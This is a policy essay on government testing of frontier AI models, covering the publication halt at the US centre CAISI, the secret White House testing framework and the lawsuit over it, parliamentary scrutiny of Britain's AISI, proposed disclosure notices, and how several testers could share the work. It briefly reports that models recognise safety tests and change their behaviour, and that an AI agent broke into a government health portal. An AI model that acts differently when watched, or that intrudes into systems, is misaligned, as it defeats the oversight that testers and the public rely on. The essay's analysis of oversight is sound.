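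The tester and the developer should both confirm each log entry within a few days, since a developer can dismiss a log that only the tester keeps as one side's complaint. One line per entry, such as "way round the filter, serious", is enough, and a small office can manage that. The method and other technical details belong in the test report, so that the parties can show the log to people without security clearance.

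A single late delivery means little, but if a developer delivers late five times in a year, each time just before a launch, the tester has grounds to ask for different terms. The log also protects developers, because it would show if testers took three weeks to pass on a flaw they had promised to report the same day.

Someone besides the two parties should read the log. In the United States this could be the Commerce Department's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. In Britain it could be the National Audit Office, which audits departments for Parliament. These auditors would need technical help to judge whether a hacking test was well designed, but they could easily check whether each side delivered what it promised.

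### Scoring companies from public evidence

Outsiders who can't see a log have to rely on what companies publish. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing, security and watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had kept them.

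The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from their wording, and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to satisfy a promise to work on "advancing privacy".

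The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, and only the lower one fits the company scores it reports.

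A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could guard its weights well, say nothing about how, and score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that full openness about security could weaken it. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies whose models produce no sound or images received the points automatically.

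The indicator closest to testing agreements is whether a company shares information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored a point, because their 2024 memoranda with CAISI allowed it to test their models directly. A company earns the point for having such an agreement, no matter how much access the testers receive. If someone repeated the study today, Google and Microsoft would presumably earn the same point for their May 2026 agreements, regardless of how long CAISI had their models.

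Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. They also suggest that companies publish a report on what they have done six months after signing. This is a modest request, and for testing agreements the shared log would supply most of the report's contents. Judging companies this way would also be fairer than searching their websites, because they would know in advance what they had to show.

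### The publication halt

Until June 2026, outsiders could also use CAISI's published assessments as evidence. CAISI lost this role during a year in which it also lost two directors.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to unnamed people in a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months.

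In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal. The removal hid little because reporters had already quoted the announcement, but it showed how easily officials could withdraw even a press release.

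The same unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the president's order on advanced models, which he had signed about a week earlier. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied on the record that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together. In the remarks quoted by Hindustan Times, she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

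The halt in publication is better established than the reasons for it. In November the Associated Press reported as fact that the centre had stopped publishing its research. CAISI went on testing models and advising other agencies, so the government kept receiving information that was no longer shared with the public.

The halt has lasted surprisingly long if it was meant to last only while officials carried out the order. They finished the voluntary framework, the order's main task concerning developers, by 1 August. Other parts of the order may have needed more time, but the government has not said which parts, or when publication might resume.

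Some of CAISI's defenders were companies it tests. OpenAI discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This support suggests that OpenAI finds the tests useful or prefers CAISI to the security agencies as a tester. It is also a little awkward, because CAISI depends on OpenAI for access to models and would then also depend on the company's lobbying to survive.

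Questions from Congress began before the August date in the AP report. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, raised the reported halt in June in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), noting that the halt came right after an order that set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The letter is evidence that concern about CAISI's silence extended beyond the president's opponents.

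### The framework nobody could read

The framework completed in August was supposed to set out the rules on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risks, intellectual property and permitted use that apply when the government receives a model, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer that took part would therefore know how the government had promised to protect its secrets, but its customers and competitors would not.

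Unnamed sources who knew about a White House meeting on 4 August said that the framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state of the art". Models whose weights anyone can download were excluded, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the sources are right, even the companies at the meeting could not be sure which of their models the framework covered. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the text "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

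On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, the letter came after the government forced Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and after OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 following talks with officials. The senators argued that a "black-box" process might drive customers towards Chinese models, a commercial argument for openness that might appeal to the administration. Neither their letter nor Budd's seems to have received a public reply.

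Pressure grew in September, when more than two dozen groups from the left and the right signed a letter asking the White House to release the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation led the letter. The groups asked for "the parameters of the process", as quoted by Semafor, rather than the results of secret tests. That request is much narrower and harder to refuse on security grounds.

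CBS News reported that the framework does not require the government or a developer to publish the results of a review, or even to disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said so. He may well be right that the process was "productive", but a developer that found it pointless, or did not take part, could have said nothing.

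Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Allen (2026) presents the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* and says that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. This claim is too strong because developers are free to ignore the framework, although a company that had just seen the government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers might not feel very free to do so.

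The White House argued that parts of the process had to stay secret because tests related to national security could contain classified information. A spokesperson added that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The first argument is sound but limited. The second is true of most government paperwork but a weak answer to a request under a law that presumes disclosure.

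On 30 October the government refused to release anything. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site that summarises the government's letter and index. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September. The records fall into three groups:

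- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May
- 28 emails and letters to AI companies, 46 pages in all, which identify the "trusted partners" that may receive a model before its release

The government has a fairly good case for withholding the partners' names. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists, which Exemption 4 may well protect. Naming the partners could also put them at risk, since an electricity company, for example, would become a more attractive target if criminals learned that it had early access to a powerful hacking model.

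The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker. The government relies on Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information, but Axios pointed out in August that the president's order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models without classifying the framework. Officials could still have classified passages that reveal the threshold. The government also cites Exemption 5. Its protection for internal deliberation usually ends when a draft becomes a policy that officials apply, but its protection for presidential communications is broader and may give the government a better argument. The third ground is a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which seems an odd basis for withholding a set of procedures.

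The Freedom of Information Act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government says there is no such part, which is hard to believe of a document that tells companies how to participate in a voluntary scheme. A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the documents it reviewed.

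### Closer control by the White House

On 12 October, while the lawsuit continued, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to two of the president's advisers, Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage CAISI, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. If so, the change began around the time of Burns's removal and before the publication halt.

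The informal reporting that two unnamed former officials described to AP in November is a looser arrangement. The two accounts agree on the direction of change but differ on how formal it was, and both rely on unnamed sources. Those sources may also have had an interest in the outcome, since the Commerce Department and the White House had been competing for control of model testing. CAISI's lack of a permanent director is easier to confirm. The head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, according to the AP text in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

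A White House official told The Information that the plan was a response to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. Events in the summer support this argument. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the government restricted it, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision.

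Supporters of the change also hope that closeness to the president would bring prominence and money. CAISI needs the money. Even by Transformer's estimate, which puts the gap lower than AP's does, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But Congress decides how much CAISI gets, so a powerful ally in the White House can only ask for a larger budget. Moving three senior people out of a small office might also leave it less able to run tests.

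Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry, though no public evidence shows that anyone has done so. For example, a week before a company announces a large American investment, a scientist may find that its model can help build a weapon. If the scientist's manager answers to an adviser who wants the announcement to go well, a "serious" finding could become "moderate" without anyone giving an improper order.

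The publication halt and the change in reporting lines matter more together than either would alone. If CAISI still published its assessments, other researchers could compare them with their own tests and notice an oddly mild result. The halt would be less worrying if CAISI still answered only to a department with no special interest in the decision. With both changes, outsiders have to trust that nobody interferes, and they have no way to find out if somebody does.

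The government could reduce this risk while keeping most of the benefits of closer coordination. CAISI's scientists could sign the technical findings, and more senior officials could add comments but not edit the text. The log would record the date of each version and who had asked for any change. An inspector general could then compare the scientists' first draft with the version that reached the president's advisers. This would be easy to arrange under any administration, and it would protect advisers from false accusations.

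Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. CAISI's mission had already narrowed towards security in 2025, so the new reporting lines continue a trend. Toh is right that secrecy spreads easily. A method for attacking a power station should remain secret, but that is no reason to keep the public from learning whether anyone tested the model.

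Congress may soon ask harder questions, because Democrats take control of its committees in January 2027 and gain the power to issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony. Lau and colleagues describe a long list of planned investigations, including one into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. They also report that some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to advise Congress after AI incidents. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, though, so the committees would have to hold CAISI to account.

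A useful hearing would cover more than why CAISI had stopped publishing. Members could also ask how many models it had tested since June, how many developers had refused a request, and whether anyone outside CAISI had asked for changes to a finding. The answers would not reveal how to attack anything. If some details were classified, the committee could hear them in closed session and publish the numbers.

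### AISI and Parliament

AISI also works with security agencies, but it has kept publishing. It has released evaluation results, a *Frontier AI Trends Report* on what advanced models can do, and Inspect, software that anyone can use to run similar tests. Its report on the July 2026 hacking exercise described AISI's own mistakes in some detail. According to Transformer, the documents that accompanied GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit AISI with finding several weaknesses but list none that CAISI found. This difference may partly reflect what the companies chose to publish.

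The Commons science committee can call for witnesses and documents, and by convention the government replies to the committee's reports within two months. This gives it an advantage over an American senator, whose letters the administration can leave unanswered. But committee members generally cannot see the full report of a sensitive test, so they depend on what AISI and the minister tell them. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already hears secret evidence about GCHQ, and a similar arrangement could cover AISI's most sensitive tests.

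*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates AISI and five other arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six standards from political theory. AISI was rated adequate on accountability, largely because of its publications and parliamentary scrutiny. It was rated failing on corrigibility, which in this paper means the power of outsiders to correct or stop an AI system. AISI cannot compel a developer to provide a model, demand changes or block a release.

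The first rating, "adequate", makes sense if AISI is the body being held to account. Parliament can learn a good deal about its work, question the minister responsible and press for changes or a different budget. AISI can answer for its own conduct even though it has little power over companies. On this reading the rating is fair, perhaps a little cautious.

But Rost uses Bovens's definition to ask whether the "governed agent" gives an account, and in safety testing that agent must be the developer. For developers, the rating looks too generous. A developer decides how much AISI learns, can decline to answer its questions, and faces little more than bad publicity if its answers are poor. Rost also notes that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer withholds a model before release. This later happened with Mythos 5.1, and a newspaper had to disclose it.

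"Strained" would be a better rating for developers' accountability to AISI, because the paper defines it as an arrangement that partly works but has defects nobody can repair without reform. "Failing" would be too harsh, because developers explain themselves to AISI and repair some of what it finds. Rost made all the ratings alone and warns that another analyst might disagree about cases like this one, near the border between "adequate" and "strained". Future ratings would be more useful if they separated the tester's duty to Parliament from the developer's duty to the tester.

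CAISI would do worse than AISI on either reading. Like AISI, it lacks power over developers, and since June it has also stopped publishing the assessments that would let others judge its work. Testing dangerous models doesn't require this kind of secrecy, because AISI has tested many of the same companies' models and works with its own country's intelligence services, yet still publishes.

Openness is a limited remedy, however. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and some models change their behaviour when they do. An honest tester could publish everything it knows about such a model and still mislead its readers. Tests also can't prove that a model lacks an ability, only that it has one. Testers should therefore report what they tried, so that readers don't take a failure to find danger as proof that there is none.

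### Disclosures that reveal no secret

Parties that disagree about how much of a report to publish can still agree on a short public notice. It needs only four facts: that a test took place, what it covered, how long it lasted, and whether any serious findings remain unresolved. An invented notice for the model with the weak filter might read:

> The testing body examined this model for hacking and biological risks over 20 working days, including eight with the final version. It tested the model with and without safeguards. One serious finding remained unresolved on the day of release.

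The notice contains no training methods, attacks or classified questions, and it won't reveal the launch date early if the parties publish it on the day of release. Anthropic has already published the length of several government tests without any obvious harm, and CAISI has announced how many evaluations it had completed by May 2026. With the notice, the parties would publish such information regularly, so a developer could not publish it only when it looked good.

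The notice should describe the scope of testing by broad subject, such as hacking or biology. Finer detail might help an attacker, and a phrase like "tested for attacks on water systems" might also reveal what the intelligence services are worried about. Where even the subject is secret, the notice could say that the government also ran classified tests. The notice should also state whether the testers had the final version and whether they could turn off the safeguards, because "20 days of testing" means much less without those facts.

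Developers will dislike the last sentence of the notice most. They could argue that criminals would learn from it that there is a weakness to look for. Criminals presumably assume that already, and they can't learn from the notice where the weakness is. If a hint is enough for people to find it, the developer has a strong reason to repair it before release. The testers could still delay publishing that sentence for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, when an urgent repair is under way.

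The parties also need to agree on what "resolved" means, or the developer could call a finding resolved as soon as an engineer has looked at it. A finding should count as resolved only after the testers have repeated the attack on the repaired version and agreed that the repair works. If they don't have time to retest, the finding stays open. If the developer thinks a finding is mistaken, it can have the finding marked as disputed and add a sentence giving its view.

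Developers that cooperate could be worse off because of the notices. A developer that admits testers and reports one open finding may look worse than a competitor that refused every test. The testing body should therefore also list major releases that it did not test and state whether the developer had offered the model. If Mythos 5.1 had been listed as "Not tested, no access before release", the public would have known at once. The testing body should also note when it was too busy to accept an offer.

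Models that never reach the public need different treatment, because a notice about one could reveal a secret project. The testing body could publish yearly totals of the unreleased models it tested, the findings still open after 90 days, and the requests for access that developers refused. Because there are only five or six large developers, readers might guess which one a total describes, so the testing body may have to delay publishing very small numbers for a year. The overseeing committee or auditor should still see the developers' names.

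All of this belongs in the agreement, since a developer is unlikely to accept a new duty to publish just after a bad result. The duty must also still apply if the government changes its mind. If the testing body has not issued the notice within five working days of release, the agreement should allow the developer to publish the same facts itself, except anything classified. Under such a clause, an instruction like the one CAISI reportedly received in June would have stopped the government from speaking, but the companies could still have published those facts.

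## Coordinating several public testers

A developer with a new model that can hack may get requests from two or more parts of the US government, from AISI and, once the model is on sale in Europe, from the EU's AI Office. Each has its own questions, forms and security rules, so the developer's engineers may have to explain the same filter several times. Some of that effort is wasted, but two teams that test the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes, so the number of requests is a poor measure of waste.

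### Who may ask for the same model

| Body | Basis for asking | Usual timing | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Agreements with five developers | Before and after release | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| NSA and its partner agencies | The June 2026 order, if the developer takes part | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Hacking |
| AISI | Voluntary cooperation | Before and after release | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, crime |
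| EU AI Office | The AI Act | Mostly after the model reaches the market | Compliance and systemic risks |
| Newer institutes, such as Japan's and Australia's | Memoranda | Mainly exchanges of information so far | Testing methods and new risks |

Public testers overlap most in Washington, where CAISI tests models for hacking under its own agreements and the NSA runs classified hacking tests under the order. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact with the US government on testing. But in May, when the White House was still considering its own review, Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how that review and CAISI's testing would interact.

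After the president signed the order, some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the review might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, and pointed to the technical expertise concentrated there. Outsiders can't tell which view is right while the government keeps the framework secret.

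A sensible division of work would have CAISI measure what a model can do and the NSA add only the questions that depend on classified knowledge. The developer would then have to explain its model only once. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the order also provides for a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. If a model broke into a network through an unknown flaw, CAISI could report the flaw to the clearinghouse, so the software's maker would not have to deal with several agencies.

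Complaints about overlap can also be part of a struggle for control. Some officials who objected to the new group were upset that Cairncross, the national cyber director, was gaining influence over model testing. An official who complains that another office is duplicating work may be right, but may also want to protect a budget.

### Waste or a second opinion

Duplication is repeated testing or reporting on the same question that creates work without adding knowledge. If AISI and CAISI both ask how a filter works, on forms that differ only in layout, the developer's second answer provides no new information. Replication can take the developer just as much time, but a second team that repeats a test may get a different result and expose an error in the first test.

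A recent British test shows why a second public tester would be useful. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a well-defended imitation of a company network. A misconfigured router had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI disclosed the error itself. If the same models also broke into a network built by another institute, readers would no longer have to wonder how much the router had helped.

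That second network would take a lot of work to build. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI could lend Zero Energy to another institute, but that institute would inherit any undiscovered mistakes. It could check how AISI ran the test, but would learn much less about whether the test itself was sound.

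Two bodies may also bring different expertise to testing the same model. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. OpenAI has divided the work among its four private evaluators in a similar way. For example, Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, according to ITPro. OpenAI evidently sees value in having several evaluators, although it chose these four itself.

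David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, was among those who warned that overzealous government testing could slow the release of models and hinder innovation, whichever agency ran it. The report of his warning gave no estimate of the delay. Because the warning was about testing in general, it is weak evidence about repeated requests.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how much staff time developers spend answering the same question for different governments. Outsiders also can't tell how many models more than one government has tested. CAISI has announced more than 40 evaluations, and a British minister said in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a record of parliamentary questions. These totals cover different periods, and one counts evaluations while the other counts models.

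In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The claim that duplication is burdensome is therefore plausible but unsupported. Developers could support it with little effort by recording the hours they spend on each request and whether they have already answered the same question for another body. The parties could add these records to the shared log of their testing agreement.

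### Seventy-two days or twenty-seven

Suppose four public testing bodies each want to test a new model for three risks: hacking, biological weapons and loss of control (the model escaping human supervision). Each test takes 6 days of the developer's staff time, so the 12 tests take 72 days.

The four bodies could instead appoint one lead tester to run all three tests, which would take 18 days of the developer's time. The other three bodies would observe and ask questions, which would take one day per body for each risk, or 9 days. The total would fall by 45 days to 27.

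This matters more to a small developer than to a large one. A company with 12 engineers to spare could assign one to each of the 12 original tests and finish in six working days. A company with only two would need 36 working days, or about 14 with a lead tester.

The saving comes from giving up nine independent tests. If each tester has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 4% with two tests and 0.16% with four. Errors are rarely independent, because testers use similar software and read the same research, so the real benefit of more tests is smaller. But the second test provides most of the improvement, and the fourth adds very little.

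Observers can't replace a second test. They might notice that the lead tester allowed too few attempts, but they couldn't find out in one day what the model would do with more. They would also have little of their own to publish if the lead tester were told to keep quiet. CAISI's halt to publication in June shows that a government can silence a tester. If CAISI had led all three tests, the public might have learned nothing about any of the risks.

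There are other options besides 72 days and 27. Suppose the developer spends 2 of the 6 days preparing documents and explaining the model, and every body could use the same documents and briefing. The developer could then do this work once for each risk.

| Invented arrangement | Developer's staff days | Full tests of each risk | What remains if one body is wrong or silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bodies test separately | 72 | 4 | Three other tests of each risk |
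| The same, but the developer prepares documents once per risk | 54 | 4 | Three other tests of each risk |
| One lead tester for all risks, three observers | 27 | 1 | No full test of any risk, if that body is the lead |
| A different lead tester for each risk, three observers | 27 | 1 | Full tests of at least two risks |
| Two full testers and two observers per risk, with documents prepared once | 36 | 2 | At least one full test of each risk |

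Having a different lead for each risk takes no more resources than having a single lead, and does less damage if one lead fails. Having two testers fully test each risk is probably the best arrangement, because it takes half the time of separate tests and still gives every risk a second full test. The two testers should answer to different governments, since an instruction to one government's agencies could silence them all.

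These figures leave out the testers' own costs and assume that every test takes the same time. A test for biological weapons might take a week of an expert's time, while a standard set of hacking exercises might run overnight. The best arrangement might change if a developer put its real hours into the table.

### Ways of sharing the work

In a joint test, two bodies work on the same model during the same period and compare what they find. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding in 2024 in which they agreed to try this. Their institutes planned a common approach to testing, staff exchanges and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. A public model was easy to start with because the institutes didn't need special access from a developer.

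Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Whittaker notes that in October 2025 both companies also reported working with AISI and CAISI to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. Joint work lets a developer set up access and hold its briefings once. But if the two bodies agree on one method and write one report, the developer gets one opinion instead of two. The bodies can avoid this by running the most important tests separately and comparing the results.

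Sharing reports requires less of everyone, because one body tests the model and another reads the report and asks questions. This suits newer institutes, including the Australian AI Safety Institute, which was still being set up when Australia and Britain signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026. AISI and its Australian counterpart will share information on what advanced models can do, work together on good testing practice and consider exchanges of staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) also lists joint research and support for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes.

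The Australian institute can therefore learn testing methods from AISI's staff instead of asking a developer to teach it. But in their published summaries, the governments do not promise access to unreleased models or recognition of each other's results. Australia has good reason to want more than training, because a model that its own institute has never tested can still harm the country. In September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

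Under mutual recognition, one body accepts another's test as if it had run the test itself. Chemical regulators already do something similar. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed in 1981 to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories had followed agreed methods. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

AI testing is not ready for mutual recognition on that scale. Chemists can repeat a standard test for years, but a model solved AISI's hardest hacking exercise the first time AISI used it. Two institutes may also disagree about how much help with a biological weapon counts as serious. They could start by recognising each other's records of what a model did, including the number of attempts and the tools it had, and draw their own conclusions. The EU's AI Office could use such records as evidence but would still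 have to decide whether a developer had complied with European law.

Common reporting formats would make coordination easier. If one institute reports that a model "solved" an exercise and another reports three successes in ten attempts, nobody can compare the results. A shared form could record the model version, the safeguards in force, the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and any known fault in the test, such as AISI's router. Testers could fill it in without adopting one another's methods. A shared form for requests would also let developers answer routine questions once.

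A common format could become a burden if every institute added its own questions until the form ran to 100 pages. The institutes should agree on a short core and let each one ask for more only when its test requires it. They should try this reform first because it saves time without cutting any tests.

### Consent and matching secrecy rules

Testers can share much less than these plans suggest unless the developer agrees. Suppose CAISI finds a way around a developer's filter and wants to tell AISI. CAISI could probably share a score its own scientists calculated. But a useful warning might have to include details of how the filter works, which the developer had revealed in confidence. The Trade Secrets Act would normally stop CAISI's staff from passing those details on, even to a friendly government, and the law of confidence would restrict British testers in much the same way.

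The testing agreement should include the developer's consent, given before the test begins, for public testers to share information with each other. It could allow scores to go to every body on an agreed list, and details of a filter only to those that test filters. Testers should not share copies of the model unless the developer gives separate permission. If there is an urgent danger to outsiders, the consent should apply automatically, because a developer may be slow to respond to bad news.

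Developers have sensible reasons to limit which agencies receive their information. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and some have powers that the original tester lacks. The AI Office can fine a developer, for example, while AISI can't, so a developer that spoke frankly to AISI might not want the AI Office to learn what it said. It may agree to sharing between AISI and CAISI but refuse to include the AI Office. AISI could reasonably accept that for routine information, but information about a serious danger to Europeans should still reach the AI Office.

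Consent to sharing a document is not enough if the recipient can't keep it confidential. Someone in London might obtain a document that officials in Washington would have withheld, because section 43 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act includes a public-interest test. Section 27 gives some extra protection to confidential information from another state, but it is also subject to that test.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if an arrangement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. AISI and CAISI test models but do not regulate companies, so it is doubtful whether they qualify. Classified information is even harder to share, because intelligence services normally forbid a recipient to pass it on without the originator's permission. Britain, for example, would normally need American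 permission to send Australia a report that drew on American intelligence.

An agreement between governments can require each recipient to protect a secret at least as strictly as the sender does, and to warn the sender when someone requests it. That rule should cover the developer's secrets and dangerous methods but not conclusions. If it covered conclusions, the most secretive government could prevent all the others from publishing. Each body should be free to publish its own findings after removing any secret that belongs to someone else.

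### The US-first request

A dispute in September 2026 showed that the existing arrangements gave AISI little protection when another government intervened. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that AISI was among the very few organisations that had received Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI.

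AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, in a letter that, by Anthropic's account, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This was somewhat reassuring, but Parliament could hardly judge whether Mythos 5.1 was such a jump when AISI had been unable to test it.

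On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Politico cited two unnamed sources, a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, so the request is fairly well established.

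The stated reason was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The senior official also said that the US should go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra is compatible with such a policy if American agencies had already finished their tests. The official's remark does not explain why Britain had to wait.

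A reasonable argument for a short head start is that if a model can find a flaw in American power stations, the government will want to repair it before more people have the model. But Britain uses much of the same software, and its testers might find a flaw that the Americans had missed. The request would not have reduced duplication either, because both governments would still have tested each model, one after the other. If American agencies used 20 days of a 30-day window, AISI would have only ten left, which was too short in the earlier hypothetical calendar.

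Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic appeared to have complied, since its announcement had limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations". It had also said it was coordinating with the US government to give more partners access, including some abroad. The companies had launched other models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, but neither confirmed whether AISI had tested them. Even a polite request would have been hard to refuse, because the government had already cut off foreign users from two of Anthropic's models that year.

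The British government avoided criticising Washington. It said that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and said of the risks from AI that "no country can tackle them alone". Officials also played down the effect of the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had spent that week at the United Nations in New York arguing that AISI should play a leading part in international AI safety.

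On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the president's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters, so the public account of the reversal comes from one newspaper. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan, the British AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. If that is right, AISI regained its access because a minister lobbied for it, since no agreement had guaranteed it.

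AISI had obtained one newer OpenAI model by 1 December, when it published results from testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. Its access to the newer model is consistent with the reported reversal but does not prove it, because it is unclear whether AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release. The institute plans to run the same exercise on other companies' models.

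While the request was in force, the testing of Mythos 5.1 came close to the case in which the lead tester is kept from publishing. AISI had no access to the model and CAISI was not publishing, so the public had no independent government result, even if American testers had examined the model thoroughly.

AISI can't prevent another government from asking a developer to delay AISI's access to a model, but its testing agreements could limit the damage. The developer could promise to tell AISI about any such request within one day, unless the law forbade this. It could also promise to deliver the model as soon as the delay ended and to allow AISI a full testing period. Britain and the United States could agree separately on a maximum head start, perhaps five days, with a written reason for anything longer. The United States might still break that agreement, but Britain would know when to object.

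## Changing and ending an agreement

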